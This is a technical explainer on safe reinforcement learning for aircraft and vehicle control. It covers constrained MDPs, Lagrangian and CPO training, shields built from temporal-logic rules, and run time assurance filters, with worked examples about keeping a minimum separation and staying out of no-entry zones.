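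The standard way to state it is a constrained Markov decision process. It keeps the usual ingredients of reinforcement learning (situations, actions, a reward $r_t$ at each step) and adds a separate cost $c_t$. For minimum separation, $c_t$ can be 1 whenever the aircraft are closer than 500 feet and 0 otherwise. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d,$$

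$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many fights, and $d$ is the cost budget. The factor $\gamma$ is at or just below 1, and values below 1 give later steps less weight. At 50 steps per second and with $\gamma=1$, a budget of 5 allows an average of a tenth of a second per fight inside 500 feet.

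Because the budget applies to an average, a policy can comply with it and still include planned violations of the limit. Suppose there are only two tactics, one that never goes inside 500 feet and one that wins more often but spends 20 steps inside. With a budget of 5 steps per fight, the best policy uses the second tactic in one fight out of four. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) makes the general point that, under a budget like this, there may be no best policy that always acts the same way in the same situation, so the search has to include policies that choose at random. Such a mixture is sensible for limits on fuel or wear, but if the limit is a border, one flight in four crosses it.

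### The Lagrangian method

According to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), the most common algorithm for problems of this kind is the Lagrangian approach. It replaces the constraint with an adjustable penalty $\lambda$, called the multiplier:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,[J_c(\pi)-d].$$

If a policy exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive, and raising $\lambda$ makes its score as bad as one likes. If it stays under the budget, the lowest score comes from $\lambda=0$, which leaves only the reward. The policy that does best against the worst $\lambda$ is therefore the best one within the budget. In practice, training alternates between the two:

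1. Set $\lambda$ to a starting value, often zero.
2. Fly a batch of simulated fights and record the average reward and the average cost.
3. Adjust the network to increase $J_r-\lambda J_c$, as if $\lambda$ were a fixed penalty.
4. Update the penalty to $\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha(J_c-d)\big)$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when policy and penalty have both settled.

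With a budget of 5 and $\alpha=0.01$, a batch that averages 45 steps inside the limit raises $\lambda$ by 0.4. A batch that averages 2 steps lowers it by 0.03, which gives the policy slightly more incentive to fly close. The method therefore also moves a policy back towards the limit when it has been safer than the budget requires. In the separation example, a budget of 0.26 per cent of passes would bring $\lambda$ to 1, the penalty that produced that rate in the table.

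Policies trained this way tend to use the whole budget. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports on PPO-Lagrangian, which combines the method with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. In the two robot tasks that the study examined closely, PPO-Lagrangian's violations always converged to the permitted amount.

The multiplier reacts late because it changes only after violations appear in the data. In one experiment by Achiam and colleagues, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within its budget until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run. Its costs then rose faster than $\lambda$ could adjust. Starting with $\lambda=1000$ kept simpler robots inside the limit but could take away much of their reward. Ji and colleagues found more pronounced swings with PPO-Lagrangian than with constrained policy optimisation, the main alternative.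 Adding a PID controller, which also responds to the current error and how fast it is changing, made strongly unsafe phases less frequent.

A hard limit seems to require a budget of zero. With $d=0$ the bracketed term can never be negative, so $\lambda$ can rise but never fall. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, point out that results then depend heavily on the starting value of $\lambda$, because a small one permits unsafe behaviour and a large one can leave the policy permanently overcautious.

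### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep the policy near its budget during training as well as at the end. CPO restricts each update to a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one that its data give reasonable estimates of their reward and cost. Among the policies in this region whose estimated cost is within the budget, CPO picks the one with the highest estimated reward. If none qualifies, it ignores reward for that update and takes the step that reduces cost most.

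The method comes with a bound on how far a single update can overshoot:

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the trust region, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost that letting the new policy choose one action can cause in any situation. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the second term is $1{,}400\,\epsilon$, so if $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the bound allows the new policy to exceed its budget by 140. The bound also assumes exact estimates, which no finite batch of fights can provide. At such settings it guarantees very little, and the evidence for CPO has to come from experiments.

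CPO did well in the 2017 experiments, and in the simplest tasks the cost followed the budget almost exactly. As a safety factor, Achiam and colleagues added a second model that predicted the chance of entering an unsafe state soon, and CPO counted that chance as cost. The policy therefore incurred cost as it approached the limit, before crossing it. This almost completely made up for the method's approximation errors.

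### Bounding the tail

CPO and the Lagrangian method both enforce what *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls expected safety. A chance constraint is stricter and limits how often the cost of a fight exceeds a cap. It requires $P(C>\ell)\le\varepsilon$, where $C$ is the total cost of one fight, $\ell$ is the cap and $\varepsilon$ is a small probability. With $\varepsilon=0.02$, up to 20 fights in 1,000 may exceed the cap, by any amount. A constraint on conditional value at risk is stricter still and requires the average cost of the worst 20 fights to be no more than the cap.

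Rare violations are hard to learn from. If one fight in 10,000 contains a violation and a training batch contains 1,000 fights, about nine batches in ten contain no violation at all, and counting violations then gives the algorithm nothing to improve. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the cost instead, which every fight helps to estimate. Cantelli's inequality turns them into a limit on the tail,

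$$P(C\ge\mu+k)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+k^2},$$

for any $k>0$, whatever the shape of the distribution.

Guaranteeing a low violation rate without assuming the shape of the distribution requires a much larger margin. In the separation example, the policy that aims at 612 feet is 2.8 standard deviations from the limit. If separation is normally distributed, the violation rate is 0.26 per cent, but without that assumption Cantelli's inequality guarantees only an upper bound of 11 per cent. To lower that bound to 2 per cent, the policy would have to aim seven standard deviations from the limit, at 780 feet.

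The caution seems justified, because Tangri and Calliess found large errors when they compared the normal curve with measured rates. The curve underestimated the chance of exceeding the cap by a factor of about two million in a task with a simulated walking robot, and by about 30,000 in a navigation task. The small percentages in the separation example deserve the same suspicion, since a real fight contains sudden reversals and lost radar tracks that a normal curve does not describe.

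The target for the Canary method was at most a 2 per cent chance of exceeding the cost cap in three simulated tasks. Canary met this target in 82 of 90 training runs, while a version of CPO with the same target met it in 2. In the navigation task, Canary earned only 4 points of reward, compared with 12 for CPO and 69 for unconstrained PPO. The cap in that task was a total cost of 100, so an episode with a cost of 90 counted as compliant. Canary also works best when costs occur often, so it suits a limit on battery use better than a separation limit that the aircraft should almost never break.

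*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits each state instead of the total cost, requiring $h(x)\le0$ in every state $x$. For a minimum separation of 500 feet, $h$ would be 500 feet minus the distance. Each state then needs its own multiplier, rather than one for the whole fight. The trained network may still break the limit, because training only approximates the solution.

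### What the benchmarks show

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (Ray et al., 2019) gave researchers a common set of tests. Three kinds of simulated robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without entering hazard zones or touching fragile objects. The budget was 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, or 2.5%. In a five-minute dogfight, the same proportion would allow an aircraft to spend 7.5 seconds within 500 feet of its opponent.

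In Ray and colleagues' tests on 18 tasks, PPO-Lagrangian removed about 97 per cent of unconstrained PPO's over-budget cost but earned only 24 per cent of its reward. CPO earned 78 per cent of the reward but still incurred 59 per cent of the excess cost. This reversed the ranking from a 2017 study that Achiam also worked on. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in harder tasks, but they also left out the predictive safety factor.

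Safety-Gymnasium, the successor, added tasks that reward a robot for speed but set a speed limit, a clear example of an active constraint. *OmniSafe* (2023), which describes a software library for such experiments, reports that unconstrained PPO incurred costs of between 550 and 960 per episode on four of these tasks, against a target of 25. Ji and colleagues report that PPO-Lagrangian cut costs on the speed tasks by 98 per cent and reward by 45 per cent.

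Navigation was harder. Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian kept its average cost within the budget in 14 of 20 navigation tasks, and CPO did so in 8. Some of these successes mean little because the policy earned almost no reward. For example, when a car-like robot had to press buttons, PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the budget but earned 1 per cent of the unconstrained reward.

None of these figures shows how often a policy avoided violations entirely. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Safety-Gymnasium is built around budgets for total cost, which is a different test from surviving every step. Wagner and colleagues therefore set the budget to zero and counted episodes without violations. They compared ten existing methods with their own, SB-TRPO, on difficult versions of the tasks. The table gives the share of violation-free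 episodes for three of them.

| Method | Car, circle | Point robot, goal | Car, goal | Car, push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 86% | 47% | 45% | 65% |
| CPO | 99% | 86% | 82% | 93% |
| SB-TRPO | 99% | 68% | 66% | 71% |

CPO looks best on safety, but its reward was negative in the last three tasks. With a cost budget of zero, most of its updates go to reducing cost and few improve its performance on the task. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only 75 per cent of the largest available cost reduction, which leaves room to improve reward. It earned positive reward on every task, but about a third of its episodes in the two goal tasks contained a violation. On the goal and push tasks, none of the eleven methods completed more than 93 per cent of episodes without a violation.

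Wagner and colleagues also gave the existing methods a budget of 15. On the easier tasks, the policies used the allowance and became less safe, while their reward hardly increased. Loosening a budget to help training may therefore lead to more violations with little benefit.

Comparisons between methods need caution. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning from their original code. In some, the safe method had easier starting positions or better-tuned settings than the ordinary method it was compared with. Once they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

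The violation rates matter more here than the rankings, and a combat policy would probably violate its limits more often than these rates indicate. Most hazards in these tasks stay still, and those that move do not try to force a violation. In a dogfight, the other aircraft may turn towards the policy's aircraft because the policy tends to give way.

Open studies of learned air combat seldom report violation rates. Lockheed's count of fights lost by flying below the hard deck is an exception. Studies of civil traffic sometimes use other measures. For example, *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors* (2026) records how far aircraft come inside a 300-metre minimum, and reports no collisions in any experiment. But it averages only over moments of violation, so the figure would be the same for one violation as for a thousand of equal depth.

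### The case for training on limits anyway

A trained policy can learn to turn away from a limit well before reaching it. For the no-entry zone, the reward doesn't need to include the 4,000-foot turning distance. If crossing the edge carries a cost, the algorithm lowers the value of the actions that led to the crossing, including those several seconds earlier, and the policy learns to turn in time. The same process can account for speed, height and the opponent's position together, whereas a hand-written rule might need a separate case for each.

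The policy also needs no model of the aircraft during flight, because the trained network computes each action directly. Wagner and colleagues note that methods which check actions in advance typically need an accurate model and can require heavy computation. Training still depends on a model, the simulator, and any error in it becomes part of what the policy learns. But the simulator can be slow and detailed, while a check in flight has to finish within a fraction of a second.

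Ray and colleagues also argue for keeping limits separate from the task because a limit can carry over when the task changes. The 500-foot rule is the same in a gunfight and in a formation exercise, whereas a tuned penalty depends on the reward it has to outweigh. They concede that critics think constraints move the specification problem without solving it, since someone still has to write the cost function correctly.

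*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines a policy that flies a wingman back to its lead aircraft. Inside 500 feet, the wingman's nose should stay at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail, and the wingman should stay at or below the lead's altitude so that the safety pilot can see the other aircraft. The study treats these as soft limits, used in training to encourage behaviour that is safer for flight tests. A penalty is suitable here because losing sight of the lead for a few seconds can be acceptable.

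For hard limits, Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at deployment, even with their own method. Training still helps, because a safety filter has to intervene less often when the policy seldom heads for a limit. Designers can also penalise the policy for triggering the filter. If the policy in the separation example would violate the limit on 0.26 per cent of passes and a filter missed one dangerous command in a hundred, about 26 passes in a million would still end in a violation. This estimate assumes that the policy and the filter fail independently. If both rely on the same sensor and it places the opponent 200 feet too far away, the policy flies too close and the filter does not correct it.

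## Shields that block unsafe actions

A penalty only discourages violations, whereas a shield blocks every action that could leave the system unable to keep a safety rule. Engineers compute the shield in advance from a logical statement of the rule and a simplified model of the world. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted shields from earlier work on other computer systems for use with learned policies.

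### From a rule to a list of safe actions

The rule is written in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with terms for time, such as "always" and "next". A rule for a no-entry zone might be "always, the distance to the zone is at least 1". Rules can also cover sequences of actions. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples, a water tank must never overflow or run dry, and its inlet valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Shields handle only safety rules, which are rules whose violations always show up within a finite time. "Never enter the zone" is a safety rule, but "eventually return to base" is not, because an aircraft that is still out might return later.

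The simplified model, or abstraction, has a finite number of states and covers only what matters to the rule. The tank's abstraction gives only ranges for the flow of water, with 0 to 1 litre per second flowing out, and 1 to 2 litres per second flowing in while the valve is open.

An algorithm then combines the rule and the abstraction into a game for two players. On each turn the environment does anything that the abstraction permits, such as draining the tank or moving an opponent, and the system answers with an action. The system loses if it ever breaks the rule. The winning region contains the states from which it can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. In control engineering this is the safe set: the states from which some available action can still keep the system inside its limits from then on. The algorithm finds it by elimination:

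1. Start with all the states that satisfy the rule.
2. Remove every state in which no action is certain to lead to one of the remaining states.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.

The shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to keep the system in the winning region. The tank holds 100 litres, and its game has 602 states. Its shield blocks opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres while nothing flowed out. Computing this shield took less than a second.

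### A vehicle near a no-entry zone

Suppose a vehicle is $d$ cells from a no-entry zone and moves towards it at $v$ cells per step. In each step it changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1 and then moves that many cells. The rule is that $d$ must always be at least 1. Braking as hard as possible from speed $v$ takes $(v-1)+(v-2)+\dots+1$ cells, so for speeds of 1 or more the winning region is

$$d\;\ge\;1+\frac{v(v-1)}{2}.$$

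The vehicle therefore needs 1 cell at speed 1, 2 cells at speed 2, 4 at speed 3 and 7 at speed 4. At $d=4$ and $v=2$ it has three options:

| Action | Next state | Cells needed at that speed | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | $d=1$, $v=3$ | 4 | Blocks |
| Hold speed | $d=2$, $v=2$ | 2 | Allows |
| Brake | $d=3$, $v=1$ | 1 | Allows |

Accelerating leaves the vehicle at $d=1$, still outside the zone, but from there even the hardest braking carries it two cells further, to $d=-1$. A shield that checked only the next cell would allow the acceleration, and at the next step no action could prevent a violation.

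Elimination gives the same result without a formula for braking distance. The state $d=3$, $v=3$ remains after the first pass because braking leads to $d=1$, $v=2$, which satisfies the rule. The same pass removes $d=1$, $v=2$ because braking from there ends at $d=0$, so the second pass removes $d=3$, $v=3$.

### Two aims and two placements

Alshiekh and colleagues require a shield to satisfy correctness and minimum interference. Correctness means the system never breaks the rule and always has at least one action available. Minimum interference means the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation that nothing could then prevent. In the example, the shield lets the vehicle hold its speed at $d=4$, although braking would leave more room.

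Because the shield interferes as little as possible, it also adds no margin of its own. A policy that benefits from flying close can therefore stay at the edge of the winning region, so any allowance for error must already be built into the abstraction.

A shield placed before the policy gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. The toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a mask that marks each action as allowed or blocked. A shield placed after the policy checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. This works with a frozen network, which needs no information about the shield. If the policy ranks several actions, the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one. Otherwise the designer has to decide how to pick a replacement. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025)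 describes the best choice as an open problem and uses the safe action closest to the original, so "accelerate" might become "hold speed".

In either position, the shield has to stay on after training, because the policy may never have learned to avoid the blocked actions.

### What the proof covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded system cannot break the rule if the vehicle starts in the winning region, the shield receives correct information about the state, and the real world behaves only in ways the abstraction allows. The proof does not depend on the network, so the result applies to any policy, however badly trained.

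The proof guarantees nothing once the environment behaves in a way the abstraction does not include. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, such behavior moves the game to a "paradise state" in which the system cannot lose, so the shield allows every action from then on. A designer could add a more cautious fallback, but the same proof would not cover it.

A correctly computed shield can still let the vehicle break the limit if its abstraction omits a disturbance such as wind. Suppose a gust that the abstraction omits can push the vehicle one extra cell towards the zone in any step. At $d=4$ and $v=2$, the shield allows the vehicle to hold its speed, which should take it to $d=2$. With a gust it ends up at $d=1$, still at speed 2, and even the hardest braking cannot keep it out of the zone.

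Adding the gust to the abstraction fixes this but makes the shield more restrictive. If the vehicle can also reverse, the winning region becomes $d\ge1+v(v+1)/2$. Speed 2 now requires 4 cells instead of 2, so at $d=4$ the shield allows only braking. If gusts can push the vehicle two cells per step and it can reverse only one cell per step, then in the worst case it loses a cell every step from any starting point, so the winning region is empty and no shield exists.

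The 500-foot minimum separation raises the same difficulty, but the opponent causes it instead of the wind. A faster opponent that turns just as hard can eventually get within 500 feet whatever the other aircraft does. If the abstraction allows for such an opponent, no action counts as safe, and the shield cannot permit any fight. Designers can avoid this by assuming that the opponent also tries to keep its distance. That assumption is reasonable in practice combat, where the training rules bind both pilots. In war, the opponent has no reason to fly as the model assumes, and may even gain by forcing the shield to intervene.

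### How the game grows

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) points out that the computation needed to build a shield grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the state and the actions. A no-entry zone with a straight edge needs only a few, such as the aircraft's distance from the edge, heading and speed. With 500 values for distance, 72 for heading and 40 for speed, there are 1.44 million possible states, which a computer can handle easily.

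A shield that enforces a minimum separation between two fighters is far harder to build. It has to track three numbers for their relative position and three for each aircraft's velocity. With 100-foot cells in a cube ten miles across and 20 values for each component of velocity, the game has about nine quadrillion states. Using only 20 values for each component of position reduces that to 512 billion, but makes each cell half a mile wide. The shield could not distinguish a separation of 500 feet from one of 2,500, so it would have to keep the aircraft much farther apart than the rule requires. Könighofer and colleagues warn that coarse models can make shields too restrictive.

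An online shield computes only the part of the game needed for the next decision. While the system carries out one action, the shield examines the states that the system could reach next and works out which actions will be safe there. This suits a warehouse robot, which has time for the computation while it drives down a corridor. But the computing time has no guaranteed maximum, so the system must be able to wait. The shield also looks only a limited number of steps ahead, and in the grid example it would have to cover the whole braking time. A fighter policy that acts 50 times a second cannot pause, and a look-ahead of three seconds would span 150 decisions. This is one reason engineers use a different kind of filter, run time assurance, for continuous flight.

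### Shields that accept some risk

A shield of the kind described so far blocks every action with even a tiny chance of making a violation unavoidable. When events are random, that can rule out almost every action. Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, tested such a shield in a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, where it allowed a reward-seeking agent only 2 per cent of its actions.

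Probabilistic shields accept a limited risk instead. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, first estimate how the other players behave by counting their moves in practice games. They then calculate, for each action, the lowest probability of an eventual violation that the system can still achieve after taking it. The shield allows an action if

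$$\delta\times\text{(risk after this action)}\;\le\;\text{(risk after the safest action)},$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\delta=0.5$, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one.

Heck and colleagues show that these earlier shields do not guarantee any limit on the total risk, because they judge each step separately and ignore the risk that the policy has already taken. One of their examples has three stages. The last carries an unavoidable 10 per cent chance of a violation, and at each of the first two the policy can choose a shortcut that adds another 10 per cent chance. One shortcut raises the total risk to 19 per cent, less than twice the minimum, so a shield with $\delta=0.5$ allows it. The shield allows the other shortcut for the same reason. A policy that takes both has a 27.1 per cent chance of a violation, even if the requirement was at most 20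 per cent.

They also prove that when the permitted probability of a violation is above zero but below 100 per cent, there are cases in which no shield can both enforce the limit and avoid interfering with policies that already meet it. Both are possible when the permitted probability is zero. Suppose the limit is 50 per cent and chance sends the system to one of two places with equal probability. In each place it can take a safe action or one that certainly causes a violation. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one place meets the limit, while a policy that takes it in both causes a violation every time. The shield has information only about the place the system has reached, so it cannot distinguish between these policies. If it blocks the dangerous action there, it may interfere with a policy that meets the limit. If it allows the dangerous action in both places, the total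 risk can reach 100 per cent.

Heck and colleagues preserve correctness by giving the policy less freedom. Their shield starts out strict and adds recorded decisions one at a time, keeping each addition only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. In a power-management task with a 1 per cent limit, an earlier type of probabilistic shield let every action through, and the chance of a violation stayed at 48 per cent. The new shield held it to 1 per cent and still allowed 79 per cent of actions. Even the slowest shield handled about 700 queries per second in a model with 1,859 states.

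These calculations assume the designer has the right probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop that assumption. They estimate each probability from samples, put a confidence interval around it, and compute a shield that meets the limit for every value in the intervals. They prove that the real system also meets the limit, with the confidence the designer chose for the intervals as a whole. In their experiments, shields built from single best estimates often missed the required safety level when data were scarce. The robust shields met it, but with too few samples the intervals were so wide that no shield could be built. The experiments are small, with 15 test episodes per measurement and three training runs, so the proof is the stronger evidence.

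*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that is updated as the policy explores and collects data. If the data put an action's risk between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows it. The robust shield is safer, but it can block so much exploration that the policy never collects the data needed to relax the shield.

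A probabilistic shield does not enforce a hard limit, and its probabilities, which come from counting an enemy's moves in earlier fights, are reliable only while the enemy keeps flying the same way. Worst-case models therefore suit combat better, even though they allow fewer actions.

### Late and noisy observations

All these shields look up the current state, but a sensor always reports a slightly older one. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) compute shields for a worst-case delay. The shield stores the actions taken since the last observation and allows only actions that are safe in every state the system could have reached since then.

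A longer delay makes the shield take longer to compute and intervene more often. In a driving simulator with half-second steps, computing a shield to protect a pedestrian took 0.8 seconds with no delay and 119 seconds with a three-step delay. In a grid game, a robot collected treasures while a child chased it. With a three-step delay, the robot's score fell from 42.5 to 26.8, and the shield's interventions rose from 91 to 122 per 2,000 steps.

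The shielded car never violated its rule in these tests. Cano Córdoba and colleagues had deliberately overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking power, but rounding to the grid still sometimes put the car in states where the shield had no safe action available. The proof no longer applied on those occasions, although nothing went wrong.

In a dogfight, the delay matters because the opponent can turn. After half a second, an opponent turning at nine times the force of gravity can be 36 feet from the position predicted from its last known velocity. The gap can grow to 145 feet after one second and 580 feet after two. A shield with two-second-old data would have to add a margin larger than the 500-foot minimum itself.

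Sensor noise can be handled the same way if the error has a known maximum, which the shield can subtract from the measured distance to the zone. Many sensors have no such maximum, and larger errors are only less likely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) accounts for this noise by reducing an action's probability according to how likely it is to be unsafe, instead of only allowing or blocking it. This makes better use of uncertain readings, but it balances safety against reward, so the limit is closer to a soft one.

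### Rules that change during a mission

Each shield enforces one rule, but the limits on a mission can change in flight, for example when a commander closes an area. Computing a shield in advance for every possible rule quickly becomes infeasible. Corsi and colleagues studied a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves, and they divided its surroundings into 400 cells. Any combination of cells could be blocked, so there were $2^{400}$ possible rules.

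The method instead computes one small shield per cell and combines the relevant ones during operation. The combined shield starts with the actions that all of them allow, but two shields may depend on different escapes. If an obstacle on the left requires a right turn and an obstacle on the right requires a left turn, no action satisfies both. The algorithm removes states where this happens, then the states that lead to them, and so on, much as in the original elimination.

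Corsi and colleagues tested the method on 70 random navigation problems and report that no shield failed. Preparing the shields took between about 3 and 19 minutes, depending on the grid. Adapting them took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than computing new ones. But each step of the simulated robot lasted a tenth of a second, so the slower adaptations could not run in real time. The robot also sometimes got stuck, because a shield guarantees that a safe action exists but not that the action makes progress toward the goal.

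Switching shields is risky because the new shield may be unable to guarantee safety from a state that was safe under the old one. Corsi and colleagues address this by treating everything beyond sensor range as an obstacle and keeping the old shield until the new one covers the robot's current state. Their proof assumes that all obstacles stay still, so it does not apply to an opposing aircraft.

A no-entry zone doesn't move, but a commander can declare a new one too close for a vehicle to avoid. In the grid example, a vehicle moving at speed 3 needs 4 cells to stop, so no shield can keep it out of a zone declared 2 cells ahead. If a fighter needs 4,000 feet to turn, a new boundary must be at least that far ahead of it or take effect only after the aircraft has had time to turn.

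## Run time assurance for aircraft

Run time assurance (RTA) works directly with the equations of motion instead of a shield's grid of states. Many times a second, a computer checks whether a simple, trusted manoeuvre could still keep the aircraft inside its limits. If the policy's next command would make that impossible, the computer replaces or corrects the command.

### The parts of an RTA system

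*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual design. A primary controller flies the mission. It can be a learned policy, a human pilot or anything else that nobody has proved safe. A backup controller can do very little, perhaps only a level turn away from a no-entry zone, but engineers can check it thoroughly. A monitor compares the aircraft's position and motion with its limits, and decision logic determines which controller's command reaches the control surfaces.

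The decision logic also has to return control to the learned policy. An unlatched system does this as soon as the danger has passed. Near a boundary, the policy can then turn back towards the zone and trigger the backup again. This rapid switching, called chatter, wears out actuators. A latched system prevents chatter by keeping the backup in charge until a separate condition holds, such as the aircraft having finished its turn. In a fight, however, this commits the aircraft to several seconds of flying that an opponent can predict.

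As with a shield, engineers can retrain the policy without verifying the filter again. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller and see RTA as an addition to it.

### Calculating the safe set

Like a shield, an RTA filter has to keep the aircraft in the safe set. Many RTA systems use a subset of it, containing the states from which their specific backup controller can keep the aircraft inside its limits.

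Suppose an aircraft flies at 250 metres per second towards the straight edge of a zone, and its backup is a level turn at 5 g. In such a turn the wings produce five times the lift of level flight. Part of the lift holds the aircraft up, and the rest gives a sideways acceleration of $g\sqrt{5^2-1}$, about 48 metres per second squared. The turn radius is

$$R=\frac{v^2}{g\sqrt{5^2-1}}=\frac{250^2}{48}\approx 1{,}300\text{ metres},$$

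or about 4,300 feet. An aircraft flying straight at the edge gets 1,300 metres closer to it before it is flying parallel. If half a second passes between the measurement and the start of the turn, it covers another 125 metres, so the backup has to take over at 1,425 metres.

At a shallower angle the aircraft needs less room. Let $\psi$ be the angle between its heading and the edge, so that 90 degrees means straight in, and let $\tau$ be the delay. The backup needs a distance of

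$$x_{\min}=R(1-\cos\psi)+v\tau\sin\psi.$$

| Angle to the edge | Turn (m) | Delay (m) | Total (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 78 | 43 | 121 |
| 30° | 174 | 63 | 237 |
| 60° | 650 | 108 | 758 |
| 90° | 1,300 | 125 | 1,425 |

Below about 11 degrees, the delay uses up more distance than the turn.

A formula like this defines the safe set explicitly and takes almost no computing to check in flight, but it holds only for the backup manoeuvre it assumes. Hobbs and colleagues work out a similar formula for a vehicle that always turns the same way. If that is the long way round, the turn needs $R(1+\cos\psi)$. At 30 degrees to the edge, that is about 2,430 metres instead of 174. Guardrails, the filter that flew on the X-62A in 2024, chooses whichever direction gives the shorter turn.

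For most aircraft and manoeuvres no such formula exists. The alternative is to simulate the backup manoeuvre forward from the current state, over and over during the flight. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* combines the results in one number:

$$h_I(x)=\min\Big\{h_b\big(\phi(T)\big),\;\min_{0\le\theta\le T}h\big(\phi(\theta)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $\phi(\theta)$ is the simulated state after $\theta$ seconds of the backup manoeuvre, and $h$ is positive inside the limits. The function $h_b$ is positive in a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe, such as those after a completed 180-degree turn. If $h_I$ is positive, the backup manoeuvre stays inside the limits throughout and ends in one of these safe states.

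This method adapts easily to a new boundary, which only changes an input to the simulation. Its weakness is that it has to predict far ahead. A 180-degree turn at 5 g and 250 metres per second takes about 16 seconds, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise. The computer also checks only a finite number of points along the path, so in principle it can miss a brief violation between two points.

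The simulation has to follow the backup controller. A common but mistaken shortcut, discussed by Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, is to simulate the untrusted controller and switch to the backup when the simulation predicts a violation. With a look-ahead of three seconds, such a system would let the aircraft in the example fly to within 750 metres of the edge before switching, although the backup would need almost twice that distance to avoid crossing it.

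Miller and colleagues also show that the correct method can be needlessly strict. A policy might briefly enter a state from which it could recover but the backup could not, perhaps because the policy would turn harder. A filter that relies only on the backup has to prevent this.

### Switching and correcting

The simplest intervention is the simplex switch. Let $u_{\text{des}}$ be the command the policy wants, $u_b$ the backup's command, $S$ the safe set, and $x^+$ the predicted state one step after using the policy's command. The aircraft receives

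$$u=\begin{cases}u_{\text{des}} & \text{if } x^+\in S,\\ u_b & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the aircraft starts in the safe set, it stays there, because either the policy's command leads to another safe state or the backup takes over while it can still keep the aircraft safe. In the example, the switch does nothing until 1,425 metres and then commands a full 5 g turn.

A barrier-function filter intervenes earlier and more gently. It needs a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. At each step it solves

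$$\min_u\;\|u-u_{\text{des}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)+k\,h(x)\ge0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $k$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The result is the smallest change to the policy's command that satisfies the condition. Far inside the safe set $h$ may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all.

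The distance $x$ to the zone is a poor choice for $h$, because at any instant its rate of change depends only on speed and heading, and the turn command cannot affect it. The turning distance has to be part of the function. Leaving out the delay, $h=x-R(1-\cos\psi)$ works. If the aircraft turns away at a rate $\omega$, then $\dot h=-(v-R\omega)\sin\psi$, and the condition becomes a minimum turn rate:

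$$\omega\;\ge\;\frac{1}{R}\left(v-\frac{k\,h}{\sin\psi}\right).$$

With $k=0.25$ per second, an aircraft flying straight at the edge meets no restriction until it is 2,300 metres away. If it is pointing straight in at 1,800 metres, it has to turn at 5.5 degrees per second or more. At 1,300 metres the minimum is 11 degrees per second, the full 5 g turn. If the policy is already turning the aircraft away at 8 degrees per second at 1,800 metres, its command stays the same. With $k=1$ the restriction starts only at 1,550 metres and tightens four times as fast, which gives the policy more room but makes the intervention more abrupt.

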